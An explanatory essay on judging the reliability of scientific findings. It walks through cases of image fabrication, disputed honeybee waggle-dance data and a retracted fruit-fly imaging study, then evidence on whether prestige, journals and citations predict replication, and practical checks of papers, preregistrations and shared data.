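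Removing outliers is not misconduct in itself. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, compared 92 psychology articles that reported removing outliers with 61 that reported no exclusions. They found no significant difference in typical p-values, sample sizes or reporting errors, perhaps partly because some of the 61 had removed outliers without reporting it. Undisclosed removal guided by the hypothesis is much more harmful. In simulations with no real effect, *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* found that dropping the participant who least fitted expectations raised the false positive rate noticeably above 5 percent. According to the tutorial, such choices can come from unconscious bias, but may amount to fraud if a researcher makes them systematically over many studies. The ORI could call Anderson's edits falsification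 because it had evidence, including his admission, that he made them knowingly.

### A result that nobody else in the lab could repeat

The Transmitter's *A scientific fraud. An investigation. A lab in recovery* is about an unnamed postdoctoral researcher in Brenda Bloodgood's lab at the University of California, San Diego. In a 2019 paper in *Cell*, the postdoc reported that different kinds of electrical activity switch on the gene NPAS4 in different parts of a neuron, sometimes far out in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The postdoc later used the data in grant applications that brought in more than $1.4 million and in a job talk that led to a faculty position.

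Nobody else in the lab could repeat the result. When Pei-Ann Lin Acosta, a new graduate student, tried and failed, Bloodgood at first blamed Acosta's inexperience. Then the lab ran out of the original antibody, the molecule that attaches to NPAS4 and makes it glow under the microscope, and struggled to find a good replacement. Acosta and the postdoc worked together at the bench but couldn't find the problem, and Acosta eventually moved to another lab. Another student, Andre DeSouza, tried for several years without success and left with a master's degree, partly for personal reasons.

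In April 2023 a third student, Daniel Heinz, looked through the postdoc's raw images to see what a successful experiment should look like. He recognised a dendrite that seemed to be the mirror image of one in the published paper. Only the dendrites of some neurons glowed in the paper, but in the raw image entire cells were bright and the background was almost black. Antibody staining is usually messy, so Heinz suspected that the image actually showed tissue from a mouse engineered to make a fluorescent protein. Before telling Bloodgood, he wrote down each problem, with file names and the evidence that would support or refute his suspicion.

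At this point the wrong image could still have got into the figure by accident. The postdoc first called it a mistake, then admitted manipulating images in one figure but stood by the finding. Bloodgood asked for the location of every image behind that figure and a description of each step of the analysis. Hundreds of images were missing from the list, and the postdoc sent them in June. Microscopes store the time of capture in the image file, and Heinz saw that the great majority of these were only a few weeks old, which an innocent mix-up could not explain because the paper was four years old.

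The postdoc then confessed to altering images in Photoshop, inventing data for genetic experiments that never took place, and adding fabricated data to make samples look larger. Two universities and the ORI found misconduct, and the co-authors retracted the paper in June 2024.

Records kept for other purposes can also expose fabrication. The Transmitter reports that investigators examining another study, in cancer neuroscience, found that its experiments would have required more animals than the scientists had bought.

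### Disputed graphs of dancing bees

Honeybees signal the distance to food with a waggle dance, in which a longer waggle means a longer flight. Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues reported in a series of well-known papers that bees judge distance by how much the scene moves past their eyes. Luebbert and Pachter (2024), in *The miscalibration of the honeybee odometer*, alleged duplicated figures, signs of data manipulation and incorrect calculations in papers published between 1996 and 2010. Their critique covers ten papers, all co-authored by Srinivasan. Laura Luebbert became suspicious in 2020 while preparing for a student journal club, according to The Transmitter's *Postdoc’s grad-school sleuthing raises questions about bee waggle-dance data*.

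The clearest problem is that identical graphs appear with different labels. In a 1997 paper, one graph appears first as a test in still air with a sample of 19 and then as a control with a sample of 35. Another appears with a tunnel length of 3.2 metres and a sample of 121, and later with 7.6 metres and 71. Srinivasan, Tautz and Stuart (2024), in *Response to Claims Made by Luebbert and Pachter*, accept the errors. They say that the first pair shows a single control experiment, but nobody can now tell which sample size is right. In the second pair, they say, the later figure apparently contains the wrong graph. They blame data entry errors and deny manipulation. They add that the 1997 paper cited an earlier account of the same work, which is a reasonable defence of reusing graphs but does not explain why the labels changed.

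The evidence is weaker for a set of curves showing how bees land. Luebbert and Pachter stretched some of the curves and flipped one upside down to show that many of the points then coincide. Srinivasan and colleagues answer that the flipped curve has 12 points while the curve it was compared with has 20, that the two plot different quantities, and that several points still don't match. Landing curves are smooth and have similar shapes, so enough stretching can probably make short sections of unrelated curves overlap. An exact match between two irregular graphs is much less likely to occur by chance.

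One of the allegations is really a scientific disagreement. In a 2000 paper in *Science*, Srinivasan's group fitted a line to the dances of bees that had flown to outdoor feeders:

waggle duration in milliseconds = 96 + 1.88 × distance in metres

To calibrate the bee's sense of distance, the original researchers used only the slope of the fitted line, which gave 17.7 degrees of image motion per millisecond of waggling. Luebbert and Pachter included the 96-millisecond intercept and got 13.9 degrees. The original researchers say they left the intercept out deliberately because they wanted the rate during cruising flight. Anyone can check both calculations from the published numbers, so the choice is not a sign of dishonesty.

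### Checking whether numbers are possible

Luebbert and Pachter also tested whether the published averages were possible. The camera took 25 frames per second, so each waggle's measured duration should be a multiple of 40 milliseconds. The total duration of all the waggles in a condition, which is the average times their number, should then be a multiple of 40 milliseconds too. It was not in any of the ten conditions.

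This test was too strict because the paper had rounded its averages to one decimal place. When Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for rounding, six of the ten averages matched. They attributed the other four mismatches to inconsistent rounding or to a few waggles dropped after the video analysis. Rounding cannot explain two of these, at 60 and 350 metres, but a slightly different number of waggles could.

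The six matches are not strong evidence in the authors' favour either. With 92 waggles, the possible averages are only 0.43 milliseconds apart, so an invented number with one decimal place would match about 23 percent of the time. With 345 waggles, it would match about 86 percent of the time. Someone who made up all ten averages could expect about four to match. Such checks work much better on small samples and on numbers with more decimal places.

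The critics' other statistical argument was that the line fitted too well. The eight outdoor averages in the *Science* paper have an R² of 0.997. Luebbert and Pachter simulated the experiment 100,000 times, using the published averages and standard deviations, and got a fit at least that good only 0.6 percent of the time. A second version of the simulation, in their supplement, gave 19 percent.

Stuart (2024), in *Miscalibration of simulations*, identified two faults. An average of n independent values has a standard error of

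standard deviation / √n

In their main simulation, Luebbert and Pachter drew one value per bee, although the original researchers had averaged many waggles from each. At 60 metres, 3 bees had produced 92 waggles, so if the waggles were independent, the simulated average was about 5.5 times too noisy. The simulations also added random error to the published averages, which already contained some. Stuart argued that they should have added it to the fitted line instead, and reran Luebbert and Pachter's code with each combination of assumptions. The table gives the share of simulations that fitted better than the published data.

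| Starting point | One value per bee | One value per waggle |
|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 0.53% | 19.53% |
| Fitted line | 0.92% | 96.67% |

Stuart is right about the starting point. The number of independent values is less clear, because waggles from the same bee resemble one another, as neurons from the same mouse do. The correct figure therefore probably lies between 0.92 and 96.67 percent. If every waggle were independent, almost all experiments would give a straighter line than the published one, so an R² of 0.997 would not be surprising even if the bees differed somewhat from one another. Nobody can work out how much these bees differed, because the raw data no longer exist. Stuart co-wrote the authors' reply and so is not neutral, but anyone can repeat the calculation with the critics' public code.

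Another suspicious number did turn out to be wrong, or at least could not be reproduced. A 2005 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) reported an R² of 0.999 for a curve. The critics recalculated it as 0.918 and the authors as 0.911. The authors suggest that someone typed the wrong number or used a method that has no surviving record.

The authors describe the errors in the 1996 and 1997 papers as "corrected", but in June 2024 the *Journal of Experimental Biology* issued expressions of concern about both, which warn readers of a problem without resolving it. According to the notice for the 1997 paper, nobody can determine the reasons for the discrepancies without the original data. Srinivasan took sole responsibility and said that the conclusions were unaffected. In August 2024, *Science* said that it stood by its paper "at this time", and The Hindu reported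 that *PNAS* was investigating the 2005 paper. Neither journal appears to have announced a decision since then, and there appears to have been no official finding of misconduct.

Both sides now accept that several labels and sample sizes were wrong. They still disagree about whether carelessness explains all the errors, and may never settle that without the raw data. Srinivasan and colleagues say that other laboratories have replicated the main findings. Such replications are good evidence about how bees judge distance, but they can't show where a particular graph from 1997 came from.

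### An error that another lab found

In 2023, Scott Waddell's group at the University of Oxford reported in *Nature* that fruit flies remember a reward better if they learn to associate it with a colour and an odour together, even when a later test uses only one of the two. The group concluded that this training makes neurons that normally respond to colours part of the odour memory. Part of the evidence came from voltage imaging, which uses fluorescence to track a neuron's electrical activity. After the combined training, the odour alone seemed to excite those neurons instead of inhibiting them.

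Gaby Maimon, who runs a lab at Rockefeller University, was curious about the imaging and asked to see the data. His team found that an image-processing error had created the signal, Waddell explained in The Transmitter's *Researchers retract multisensory learning paper after failed replications*. Waddell's group checked and found the same error. When it repeated the imaging, it replicated the behavioural results but didn't get a robust signal. It retracted the whole paper in March 2026.

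*Nature*'s *Retraction Note* (2026) describes the authors' replication experiments and reanalysis but does not mention the other lab, so someone who read only the notice would think the authors had discovered the error without help. Waddell has publicly praised Maimon's team for privately pointing out the error to the authors.

The group has since submitted the work to *eLife* without the imaging, as *Multisensory learning recruits visual neurons into an olfactory memory engram* (Okray and colleagues, 2026). They repeated key behavioural experiments with new flies, and they stress that they had formed their explanation before making any recordings. But the recordings were a test of that explanation, and their results are no longer usable. One referee called the mechanism "less complete and more inferential" without them. Another pointed out that the colour neurons might carry information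 about the particular odour or simply make other neurons more active. The claim about mechanism has lost its most direct evidence, though the behavioural effect is about as well supported as before.

### How far to trust a warning sign

Failed repeats are a better warning when a lab counts them together. In San Diego, each failure had its own plausible excuse, so the lab passed the problem from one trainee to the next for years. Suppose each of three students has a 70 percent chance of repeating a genuine result. If their attempts are independent, all three will fail only about 3 percent of the time. But if they all use the same bad antibody, three failures are hardly more informative than one.

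Missing raw data are a serious warning sign when a paper is recent and the lab had promised to share them. They mean much less for experiments from the 1990s, when researchers kept records on media that few people can still read. The loss also harms innocent authors, who can't clear themselves. A complete set of files doesn't prove that a result is genuine either, since the San Diego postdoc produced new images to fill the gaps, and the files' creation dates revealed more than the images did.

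Results that look too regular have several possible causes. The correlation that puzzled van den Berg and a colleague was partly the product of a fitting error, and averaging many waggles would make any straight line look cleaner. Critics can also miscalculate what counts as "too regular", as the bee simulations show. A careful falsifier can leave in enough noise to make the data look natural.

Most researchers probably look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them, so the honest errors that survive into print will tend to favour their hypotheses. A favourable error is therefore weak grounds for suspecting falsification. The false signal in the fly study fitted the group's explanation very well.

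An author's manner is an especially poor guide. Srinivasan and colleagues accused their critics of assuming dishonesty and of never contacting Srinivasan or Jürgen Tautz, another of the original researchers. An innocent person might be just as angry. The San Diego postdoc, by contrast, supplied a spreadsheet, instructions and hundreds of images when Bloodgood asked for them. A response deserves more trust if it gives an outsider the means to prove the author wrong, as Waddell's did when he let another lab examine his data.

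## Do reputation, journal and citations tell you whether a finding holds?

Few readers can examine another lab's images themselves, as Gaby Maimon's team did. Most rely on signs that are easier to see, such as a famous name, a prestigious journal or many citations. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to rely on other people's authority, and researchers have tested whether these signs predict whether a finding holds.

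### Trusting people who know more

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argued that much of what people know rests on trust. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies and might not be able to judge them. According to Hardwig, they can still have good reason for the belief, because they can have good reason to think that someone else does. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because an amateur's inquiry would usually be cruder than an expert's.

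Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Computational neuroscience has the same problem on a smaller scale. A modeller who fits a network to another lab's recordings has rarely checked the surgery, and whoever did it may not be able to read the modeller's code.

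This argument explains why people must trust someone, but it is little help in choosing whom to trust. Hardwig conceded that asking one expert about another only extends the chain of trust, and that a layperson may have to suspend judgement when experts disagree.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He asked how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. He also distinguished real experts from "reputational" ones, whom many people believe to be experts whether or not they are. The examples and the last column below apply his list to a dispute about a brain model.

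| Goldman's kind of evidence | Example | Is it reputation? |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One modeller answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered | No, although a polished manner can pass for a good argument |
| Agreement from other experts | Most people in the field side with one modeller | Yes, unless they checked for themselves |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | One modeller has a prize and a chair at a famous university | Yes |
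| Interests and biases | One modeller sells software based on the model | No |
| Track record | One modeller's earlier predictions came true | No, if the novice looks at the predictions themselves |

Publication in a leading journal is a form of appraisal, since it means an editor and a few reviewers approved of the paper. Citations are a looser form of appraisal or agreement, by many people.

Goldman showed that agreement can be worth nothing. Suppose one expert endorses 80 percent of true findings and 40 percent of false ones, so that an endorsement is twice as probable if the finding is true. If a second expert is equally good and judges independently, then a joint endorsement is four times as probable if the finding is true (0.64 against 0.16). If the second expert merely repeats the first, it is still only twice as probable. In general, the second opinion adds support only if

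P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) > P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

The second expert's agreement adds no evidence even if they go along with the first only 70 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

Many citations probably fail this test. Researchers usually cite a paper because they need its conclusion, not because they have rerun its analysis, and Hardwig observed that most footnotes citing references are appeals to authority. Goldman also worried about biases that a whole field shares, because asking more of its members then gives the same wrong answer. If everyone in a subfield uses shuffled splits, their agreement about the resulting brain scores is weak evidence.

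### Famous authors and universities

*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) is the broadest test of whether authors' standing is related to replicability. It used a machine-learning model to estimate, from the text of 14,126 papers, how likely each was to replicate. The sample included nearly everything that six leading psychology journals published over 20 years. The prestige of an author's university was unrelated to a paper's estimated replicability. Estimates were somewhat higher for authors with more publications and citations over their careers, and lower for papers that attracted more media attention.

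These are correlations with a model's predictions, not with actual replications. The model was trained on the texts of 388 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicates among them and 3 papers with contradictory labels. The duplicates could have leaked information into the test data, but a version they trained without these entries was about as accurate as the original (70 percent against 68). More seriously, they found that the model's estimates also correlated with features of the writing, such as the number of nouns. If prolific authors write in a style that the model scores highly, they will get higher scores even if their findings are no more replicable. Errors in the scores could equally hide a real advantage for prestigious universities.

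Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* by reanalysing 110 articles from leading journals that required authors to share data and code. They reproduced more than 85 percent of the claims, and 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction, under other reasonable analyses. Six teams then tested 12 hypotheses, specified in advance, about what makes results robust. Robustness did not correlate with author characteristics, but more experienced reanalysis teams found lower robustness.

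With 110 articles, the study could have missed a weak link. If each article counts once, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.26 or more for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The study also tested only reproducibility and robustness, not replication.

Both studies looked only at papers published in leading journals, which may hide some of the value of a good reputation. If editors give well-known authors the benefit of the doubt, unknown authors need stronger evidence to get published. Well-known authors might then submit better manuscripts on average without their published papers being any better. For someone reading a published paper, though, the comparison among published papers is the relevant one.

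### Prestigious journals and heavily cited papers

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) compared impact factors and citation counts with three signs of quality in the behavioural and brain sciences: reporting errors, which software had checked for in 667,208 statistical tests from 45,144 articles; the strength of the statistical evidence; and the results of 190 replication attempts. Both measures predicted quality weakly and inconsistently, and higher values sometimes went with lower quality. Dougherty and Horne did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory.

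An earlier study of cognitive neuroscience found that journals with higher impact factors tended to publish studies with lower statistical power (a correlation of about −0.42). One possible reason is that small studies exaggerate the effects they detect, and editors of leading journals like striking effects.

Peer review may also be too erratic for acceptance to mean much. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where computational neuroscientists also publish, in which two panels independently reviewed the same sample of submissions. Their decisions scored about 60 percent on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 78 percent is pure chance. In an older experiment, researchers changed the authors' names on 12 published psychology articles and resubmitted them. Reviewers rejected most of them, citing serious flaws in the methods. The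 original names may have impressed the first reviewers, but the two sets of reviewers might have disagreed even if the names had stayed the same.

The evidence suggests that heavily cited papers are slightly less likely to replicate. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations with the results of three replication projects, which covered about 140 studies in psychology and economics and in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. *Pandora's Box* describes their finding that studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded. Experts had predicted the replication results well, so a failure to recognize doubtful findings probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Surprising results may both attract attention and be wrong more often.

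The gap in citations did not change after the replication projects published their results, which suggested that researchers were ignoring the failures. But in a larger study, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*) followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that citations fell by 14 percent on average after the failure was published. The papers still received most of their expected citations, though some of those may come from critics, which a citation count doesn't show.

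Across these studies, the link between a paper's citations and its replicability is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found no link, Dougherty and Horne found an inconsistent one, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found a negative one in a fairly small sample. Results from SCORE, the large DARPA programme, are similar. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared whether findings held up with a range of other possible signs of credibility. The median strength of the correlation was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation.

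### Do these results carry over to neuroscience?

None of these studies looked separately at computational neuroscience. The closest evidence is the correlation between impact factor and statistical power in cognitive neuroscience, but power matters much less for a simulation than for an experiment. The software Dougherty and Horne used reads only results reported in psychology's standard format, so it would miss most modelling papers.

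The exact numbers should therefore not carry over, but the reasons behind them probably do. Neuroscience editors also like surprising results, and neuroscientists also cite papers they have not checked. Reviewers may find a simulation even harder to judge than a survey, because the errors can be in code they never run. But a rich lab may employ engineers to test its software and may record from more animals, so a famous name could be a better sign of reliability in neuroscience than in economics. Until someone measures this, prestige deserves little weight in either direction.

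### An eminent neuroscientist with 32 retractions

Few neuroscientists have had higher standing than Eliezer Masliah. He was director of neuroscience at the National Institute on Aging, part of the US National Institutes of Health, from 2016 to 2024, and his division oversaw research worth nearly $2.6 billion a year. He has co-written more than 800 papers, many of them about a protein with a key role in Parkinson's disease, and his work has over 147,000 citations. Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026) reports that he had 32 retractions by November 2026, 15 of them from that year, following allegations and findings of misconduct.

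The case shows that a researcher can rise this high on unreliable papers, and that 147,000 citations don't guarantee that problems will be exposed early. It doesn't show how often eminent researchers publish unreliable work. Suppose 2 percent of eminent researchers and 2 percent of obscure ones falsify data. Eminence would then be useless for predicting who falsifies data, but most of the well-known scandals would still involve eminent people, because critics examine their papers more closely and journalists find them more newsworthy. Finding out whether eminence raises or lowers the risk would require checking comparable samples of both groups equally hard. The count of 32 also has to be compared with the researcher's total output, since a person with 800 papers has far more chances of a retraction than a person with 20.

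### What predicts replication better

Researchers can often tell which findings will replicate. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay one dollar only if a study replicates, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a forecast of 70 percent. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared such markets with group discussions, using forecasts for 3,000 papers. The markets correctly classified 73 percent of the 37 replications used to check the forecasts, and the discussion groups 68 percent. With either method, a finding that replicated had about a 76 percent chance of having a higher forecast than one that failed.

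Basic facts about a study predict whether it will replicate about as well. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four replication projects and got 70 percent right. They then registered predictions for a new project in advance and got 71 percent right. Useful features included the sample size, the effect size and whether the claim was about one variable or an interaction between two. For example, "the drug slows learning more in old mice than in young ones" is an interaction. In an experiment with equal groups, the estimate of that interaction has twice the margin of error of the estimate of the drug's average effect, because it is a difference between two differences.

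The p-value is informative for a similar reason. If a study reports p = 0.04 and the true effect is exactly as large as reported, a repeat with the same sample size has about a 54 percent chance of reaching significance. For a study reporting p = 0.001, the chance is about 91 percent. If the true effects are half as large as reported, the chances fall to 18 and 38 percent. An analyst who tries alternative analyses until one reaches significance will also tend to get a p-value just under 0.05.

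Forecasters may not need inside knowledge of a field. Suzanne Hoogeveen and her colleagues at the University of Amsterdam told Social Science Space that they had found some evidence that laypeople can predict replications too (*What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication*, 2020). In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners and more experienced forecasters both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them. Most laypeople presumably don't know which labs are famous, so they must be judging by the claims themselves.

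Automated forecasts have a mixed record. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that three AI systems built for SCORE could not distinguish replicable claims from the rest. Newer systems did better in the later rounds of a public contest that began in 2025, described in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*. None of the 10 teams in the first round did better than giving every claim a 50 percent chance, but all 15 teams did in the second round and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the third round, 61 percent of the claims that teams rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 29 percent in the bottom fifth.

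Even the better forecasts are wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran prediction markets and surveys on 28 classic psychology findings and concluded, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting its result. All this evidence comes from research on people, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. Forecasters judging a simulation would have no comparable p-value or sample size to use.

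### A good record is different from prestige

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. His example was a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could not have judged the forecast, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day can see whether it was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such forecasts right must have some expertise, even if the novice can't follow the calculations. The equivalent for a modelling lab is a record of successful predictions, like those of the older hand-wired models of grid cells.

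Even a short track record can be strong evidence that a lab is reliable if other people did the checking. Suppose half of all labs are careful, with 80 percent of their findings replicable, and the other half are careless, with 30 percent. A finding from an unknown lab then has a 55 percent chance of replicating. If outsiders have tested three of the lab's earlier findings and all three held up, the lab is about 19 times as likely to be careful as careless, and the chance for its next finding rises to about 77 percent. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the outsiders would have reported failures too. Three successes would not be impressive if there had been twelve attempts, and a lab's website will probably list only the successes.

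A lab's track record also reflects the work of particular people on particular kinds of problems. A lab known for careful recordings may have little experience of tuning neural networks fairly, and the student who wrote its most reliable code may have left. In Brenda Bloodgood's lab, the false result came from one postdoc, and the lab's earlier work would not have revealed it. Many modelling labs have hardly any track record to consult, because so few people rebuild each other's models.

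Prestige can be indirect evidence of a good record. Goldman pointed out that experts who have proved themselves probably pass on some of their skill to the people they train, and that their opinions of other experts deserve some weight. But prestige can also come from a fashionable topic, a rich university or one spectacular paper. A long list of publications may be a sign of experience, as the results of Wu and colleagues hint, but loose methods also produce papers quickly.

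### Distrusting a lab by rumour

A reader who dismisses a paper because its lab has a bad reputation is relying on other people's unchecked opinions, just like a reader who accepts a paper because its author is famous. Goldman used rumours to show that agreement can add nothing, because hearing a story from four people is no better than hearing it from one if they all got it from the same source. Similarly, four colleagues may all say that a lab's results "never replicate" because one student once failed to run its code.

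Retractions can mislead in the same way. Scott Waddell's group retracted a *Nature* paper because of an honest image-processing error, and someone who remembers only the retraction might wrongly equate the group with a lab that made up its data.

A researcher who tried to rebuild a model and failed has first-hand evidence about it, even if the attempt was never published. The fault may still lie in the new code. Someone who hears that a lab's decoder doesn't work can ask who tried it, on which recordings and with whose code. If several colleagues are describing the same attempt, their reports count as one piece of evidence.

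## What can a reader check in the paper, the data and the code?

A reader can check a paper directly instead of relying on the lab's reputation or colleagues' opinions. The quickest checks should come first, because finding a fault in ten minutes can save a day of work.

| Time | What to examine | What this can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The paper | Whether the main result would support the main claim if the numbers are right | Whether the numbers are right |
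| An hour | Plans, referees' reports, corrections, comments and shared files | Whether the authors changed course without saying so, and whether outsiders could check the result | Whether the code produces the result |
| A day | The code and data | Whether the result comes out again and survives a reasonable change | Whether the recordings are sound, or whether new ones would agree |

### In minutes: find the claim and the figure behind it

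A reader can first write the central claim as one sentence that a result could contradict. "The hippocampus plans the coming turn" is too vague, because almost any link between hippocampal activity and turning would seem to confirm it. A testable version is "On new runs, the last second of hippocampal activity predicts a rat's turn better than its posture does." Writing this down helps the reader notice that the paper doesn't test it, since the lab with the rat decoder never compared the two predictors.

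The next step is to find the result that the claim depends on. For the rats, that is the score of 60 out of 100, rather than a striking picture of one neuron or the simulated network that shows how planning might work.

*Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers* (Mainen, 2026) maps the arguments of ten papers from the journal *eLife*. Each claim graph lists a paper's claims and links each one to a figure panel, to the data and code behind it, and to the other claims it depends on. In nine of the ten papers, Mainen found a feature of the argument that the text did not emphasise. In one paper, for example, a simulated neuron responded differently to slower and faster rhythms of inhibition. The authors matched the two rhythms with two types of inhibitory cell, but the model contained neither type, so that part of the argument is an analogy. These are one analyst's readings, and the papers'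 authors had not yet responded to them.

The reader can then count the independent units and look for a baseline and a held-out test. What to look for depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Independent units | Baseline | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation produces a phenomenon | Random seeds and parameter settings | The same model without the supposed cause | A measurement that the modellers did not use for tuning |
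| Recordings contain a pattern | Animals or people | Altered data that keep the slow drift | Trials that played no part in choosing the neurons |
| A decoder reads out information | Animals or people, then sessions | Always giving the commonest answer, or using movement alone | Whole blocks, sessions or animals |
| A trained network resembles the brain | Networks trained from different seeds, and people | Simple features and an untrained network | Whole passages, or images that nobody used for fitting or tuning |

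Suppose the decoder beats chance in all five rats. A sign test, which considers only how many animals show the effect, gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. That is not significant at the 0.05 level, although six out of six would be. A test that also uses the size of each rat's effect can give a smaller p-value, but it has to assume more about how rats vary.

The right baseline is often higher than it first appears. If the example rats had turned left 60 percent of the time, a program that always answered "left" would have been right about 60 percent of the time without using any neural recordings.

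Finally, the reader can compare the abstract with the results. Authors may write that activity "predicts" behaviour without mentioning that the accuracy was 60 percent or that the study was in mice. They may also write that one brain area predicts behaviour and another doesn't, because only one result was significant. Accuracies of 60 and 57 percent could produce that pattern, so the claim needs a direct test of the difference between the two areas.

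### In an hour: compare the paper with its plan

A preregistration is a dated, public plan for a study, ideally posted before the study begins. Binney and colleagues (2025) describe three kinds. The least demanding is a plan uploaded to an online repository. Researchers can also publish a peer-reviewed protocol as a separate paper. The strongest is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are.

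Many papers will have no preregistered plan to check. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that linked differences between people's brains to psychological differences, and only 26 (5 percent) mentioned a preregistration. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a review of EEG studies of the brain's response to mistakes, found 22 studies that mentioned a preregistration, but only 13 of them included a plan for analysing the EEG data.

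If a study was preregistered, the date of the plan matters. In 15 of the 26 preregistered studies that Wacker and colleagues found, the researchers had collected at least some of the data before they preregistered. Mainen found a more extreme case among the *eLife* papers, a brain-imaging study whose authors had submitted the preregistration after preparing the manuscript. The plan matched the paper, and Mainen saw no evidence of irregularity. But a plan submitted that late can't show that the authors chose their analysis before they saw the results.

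If a study was preregistered, the reader can compare the registered hypothesis, sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis with those in the paper. In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues found that only 15 of 92 papers matched their preregistrations completely. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, they found 385 preregistered studies, of which 92 had so far led to published papers. They compared plans and papers on eight points, and on average the papers matched 60 percent of what the researchers had registered. Peter Clayson, who led the work, said that this doesn't imply fraud, and that busy researchers probably give little priority to reporting small changes. These numbers don't show how many of the other 293 studies were unfinished and how many had disappointing results that the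 researchers never published.

A lab can have good reasons to depart from its plan. A lab that planned to use six rats and lost one to a failed implant is right to report five. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) pointed out that keeping to a plan may be neither feasible nor desirable, but that undisclosed changes mislead readers. They examined 27 preregistered articles in *Psychological Science*. Two had no deviations, one disclosed all of its deviations, and nine disclosed none. An unexplained change to the main analysis is a good reason to ask the authors what the planned analysis showed.

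A vague plan is harder to break, so it provides less protection. A lab that plans to "decode the turn from hippocampal activity" can try twelve time windows and still match its plan. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) reports that plans for 300 psychology studies often lacked methodological detail.

A reader can also check whether the main result is the planned one. Wacker and colleagues reviewed 26 preregistered studies. Of these, 21 reported a significant link between brain and psychology, but only 12 reported one that the researchers had predicted in their plan. Even a detailed plan, followed exactly, can contain a mistake, such as a way of splitting the data that leaks information.

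### In the same hour: read the comments and open the files

Some journals, including *eLife*, publish referees' reports. The most useful parts are often the objections that the authors answered with an argument when a new analysis could have settled the matter. The article's page on the journal's website should show any correction or retraction, which a PDF saved earlier will not. Anyone can comment on a paper on the website PubPeer.

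Outsiders' objections are sometimes decisive. The Transmitter reports that *Nature* retracted a 2022 paper on a new type of brain cell, against its authors' wishes, after an independent team reanalysed the data. But an unanswered comment may be wrong, and a paper may have no comments only because nobody has checked it.

Before running anything, a reader can check whether the numbers of animals, sessions and neurons in the shared files match the paper, whether the recordings are raw or already processed, and whether there is a script for the central figure. If the authors used someone else's data, their description of the dataset should match the original one.

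That last check would have been enough to expose three papers about detecting deception from EEG. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, noticed that two authors had cited one of Wolsink's datasets in two journal articles and a preprint. The dataset contained skin conductance and breathing, but the authors described several EEG channels. Wolsink had no experience in machine learning but could see that this was impossible. Wolsink's team posted comments on PubPeer and wrote to the journal. Its editor replied within an hour, and within three days the editorial board had decided to retract both articles. The preprint is no longer available.

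A similar problem came up in brain imaging. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a journal asked the psychologist Dorothy Bishop to review a manuscript based on brain scans of 50 people that her own team had shared. The manuscript's description of the dataset didn't match what her team had done, and the journal eventually rejected the manuscript. Most reviewers would not have known the data so well. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, argue that open data need safeguards because people can exploit them. Still, anyone could check what Wolsink's dataset contained because it was public.

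A reader also can't tell from a statement that "the data are available" what they can do with the data. All ten papers that Mainen examined met *eLife*'s requirement to share data. Mainen judged that the files for four of them would let a reader reproduce the figures fairly directly. Three others needed computing resources or software that the data statement didn't mention. For the remaining three, a reader could redo the analysis but would need special equipment or materials, such as a genetically modified mouse line, to repeat the measurements.

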